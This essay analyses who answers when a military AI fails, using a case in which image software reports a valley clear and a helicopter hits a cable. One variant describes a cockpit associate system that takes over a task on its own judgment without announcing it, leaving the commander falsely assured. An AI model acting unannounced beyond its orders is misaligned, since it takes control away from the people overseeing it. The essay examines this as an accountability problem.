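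The driver had looked away from the road, and the Air France pilots made serious mistakes, so they were not simply scapegoats. Elish objects to accounts that consider only their mistakes. She contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. By then, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen the fault. Armed forces could reduce the danger by not assigning blame until investigators have examined the software as well as the crew.

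Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, also warns that senior leaders may claim ignorance and let their subordinates take the blame. But he is much less willing to excuse commanders. He argues that armed forces create accountability gaps by choice or neglect, and cites the US Navy's rule that a captain answers for a collision even if she was asleep.

It is fair to hold the captain responsible largely because she can train the crew, set the watch and remove an officer she does not trust. The commander of a transport helicopter did not train the image software and probably cannot replace it. Filler's rule therefore applies better to the senior officers who chose the system and decided how crews would use it.

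### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that people blame AI systems as well as humans, though philosophers often expect them to blame only humans. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's example on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their version, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was either an experienced human or an AI, chosen at random for each participant.

 

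Participants' ratings of how wrong the bombing was, on a seven-point scale, did not differ significantly between the two pilots (p = 0.207) and differed only very slightly by country. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI pilot morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. If accident boards reacted in this way, a general could escape some blame by using an AI pilot.

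Other results depend on the situation. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reviews one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible for an accident than a human driver, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it. In a third study, a drone pilot had to either launch a strike that endangered a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice.

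An agent that only advises can also attract blame. *Intelligence brings responsibility* reports a study in which 746 people read about a driver with an AI assistant, and a follow-up in which 194 read about one without AI. People divided responsibility between the driver and the AI assistant, even though the assistant was only an instrument. The participants judged short written stories. A real inquiry has more evidence and time, but its members, and the journalists reporting on it, may start with the same reactions.

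### Command responsibility in law

In international criminal law, command responsibility can make commanders guilty of their subordinates' crimes, even if the commanders did not order them. To convict a military commander on this basis under the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, the court must find that the commander had effective command or control of the forces and failed to control them properly. It must also find that the commander knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or report them for prosecution.

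The doctrine of command responsibility fits software badly. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and a crime normally requires a guilty mind, which an onboard agent does not legally have. If an aircraft attacks a bus because its software misidentifies it as a military vehicle, there may be no underlying crime for which to hold the commander responsible. The duty to report offenders for prosecution also makes little sense for software, although a commander can ground the aircraft and report the fault.

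Prosecutors can still charge commanders for their own acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who is clearly guilty because he knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. An honest mistake about what the software can do is much less likely to be a crime. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, which discusses a 2016 legal argument by Neha Jain, points out that the supposed gap between commander and robot depends on how autonomous the robot is. An aircraft that follows stored rules is closer to a tool than to a disobedient soldier.

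Military discipline covers more than criminal law. Himmelreich quotes a US Army regulation under which commanders are responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". A service can remove an officer for poor supervision without proving a crime. If the failure of an unarmed vehicle leads to an inquiry, it will usually be a disciplinary one.

### A route reported clear

Suppose the second reconnaissance aircraft checks the valley in low evening sun. A cable crosses the valley and appears in one of sixty pictures as a thin, pale line. The image software labels the line a footpath on the slope behind, and the agent reports "route clear". The helicopter flies through low, hits the cable and makes a forced landing. Two of the crew are hurt, and the medical team arrives four hours late.

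| Who | What they decided | What they have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | To fly low after a "clear" report without opening the pictures | Whether there was time to look, and whether any warning appeared |
| Superior who set the limits | To let crews fly low after one automated check, at any time of day | Why the rules did not require a person to look for cables |
| Developer | To train the software mostly on midday pictures and let it report "clear" without listing what it had looked for | Whether the company knew of the weakness and disclosed it |
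| Tester | To pass the software after trials in good light | Whether the test report warned that nobody had tried it in low sun |
| State | To buy the system, pay for the tests and set the delivery date | Whether the schedule left time for proper trials, and how it will help the injured |

On these facts, the superior has the most to explain. Suppose the service makes 200 such checks a year, one valley in 20 has a cable across it, and the software misses one cable in ten. The chance of a miss is only 1 in 200 per flight, but the service should expect about one a year. A commander may see dozens of correct reports and never a wrong one, which encourages automation bias. The superior can see the figures for the whole fleet and could have required a higher flight path or a second look.

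The commander is answerable for choosing to fly low, but is hardly to blame if the rules allowed it and the display showed no sign of doubt. That would change if the report had included a warning such as "cables not checked in this light" and the commander had ignored it despite having time to act on it.

The developer would be more to blame if it had hidden the weakness, but suing it in the United States could be difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court protected contractors from some claims over design defects. This protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. If the developer had given such a warning, the next question would be whether the officials who accepted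 the design were to blame.

The tester's responsibility depends on what they wrote in the report. A tester who wrote "midday only" did the job, and the superior has to explain why the rules allowed evening flights. If the tester wrote only "passed", both the tester and whoever accepted the report bear some responsibility.

#### When the agent had chosen the route

Now suppose the commander gave a goal order, "find the helicopter a safe way to the landing site", and the agent picked the valley. The commander still chose to give a goal order and accepted the agent's plan, but did not choose the valley. More of the explanation has to come from the people who approved the agent for choosing routes, and from the developer who set how it weighed a short flight against the danger of cables.

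The commander's responsibility depends heavily on what the display showed before they accepted the valley route. They made a real choice if it also showed the slower but open route over the ridge. If it showed only one route and gave them 15 seconds to veto it, calling the result the commander's decision would come close to creating a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

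#### When the agent had taken over an overdue task

In another version, nobody had ordered a check of the valley. The associate system in the cockpit detected the omission, assessed the commander as too busy to deal with it, and automatically sent the aircraft. The commander has to explain the omission, and the people who approved automatic takeovers have to explain why the software could order a check in lighting conditions in which nobody had tested it.

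The takeover may have done harm, even though the valley would otherwise have gone unchecked. A commander who knew that nobody had checked the valley might have flown higher, but the takeover gave the commander false assurance about it. If the associate never announced the takeover, the commander may even have assumed that the pilot had ordered the check and looked at the pictures.

### Records that make an answer possible

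Investigators cannot tell these versions apart from the wreckage. They need records that the service decided to keep before the flight.

| Record | What it can settle in the valley |
|---|---|
| Orders, with their author and time | Whether the commander ordered a check of this road, set a goal, or gave no order |
| Limits in force | Whether the rules allowed evening checks and low flight, and who approved them |
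| The agent's proposals and refusals | Whether it offered the ridge route, or first refused the task because of the light |
| What the commander was shown, and for how long | Whether a warning or the picture of the cable ever reached the screen |
| Software versions and settings | Which image software labelled the cable, and whether anyone had tested that version |

Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. A log can help establish who should answer, but that person must still do so. He also points out that AI systems may leave better records than people, because they can store the information they processed and the options they rejected.

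An incomplete log can mislead. If it contains only "14:07:12, commander accepted route", the commander looks careless. If it also shows that three messages arrived within ten seconds and that the picture of the cable was two menus away, the display designer also has to explain the design. The service should therefore record what the screen showed as well as which buttons the commander pressed, and send the most important entries to another vehicle or a ground station in case the aircraft is lost.

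Investigators also need access to the software. If the developer replaces the image program the next morning and keeps no copy, nobody can run the old version on the sixty pictures to find out whether it misses the cable every time. The purchase contract has to secure that copy and the right to test it without the developer's permission.
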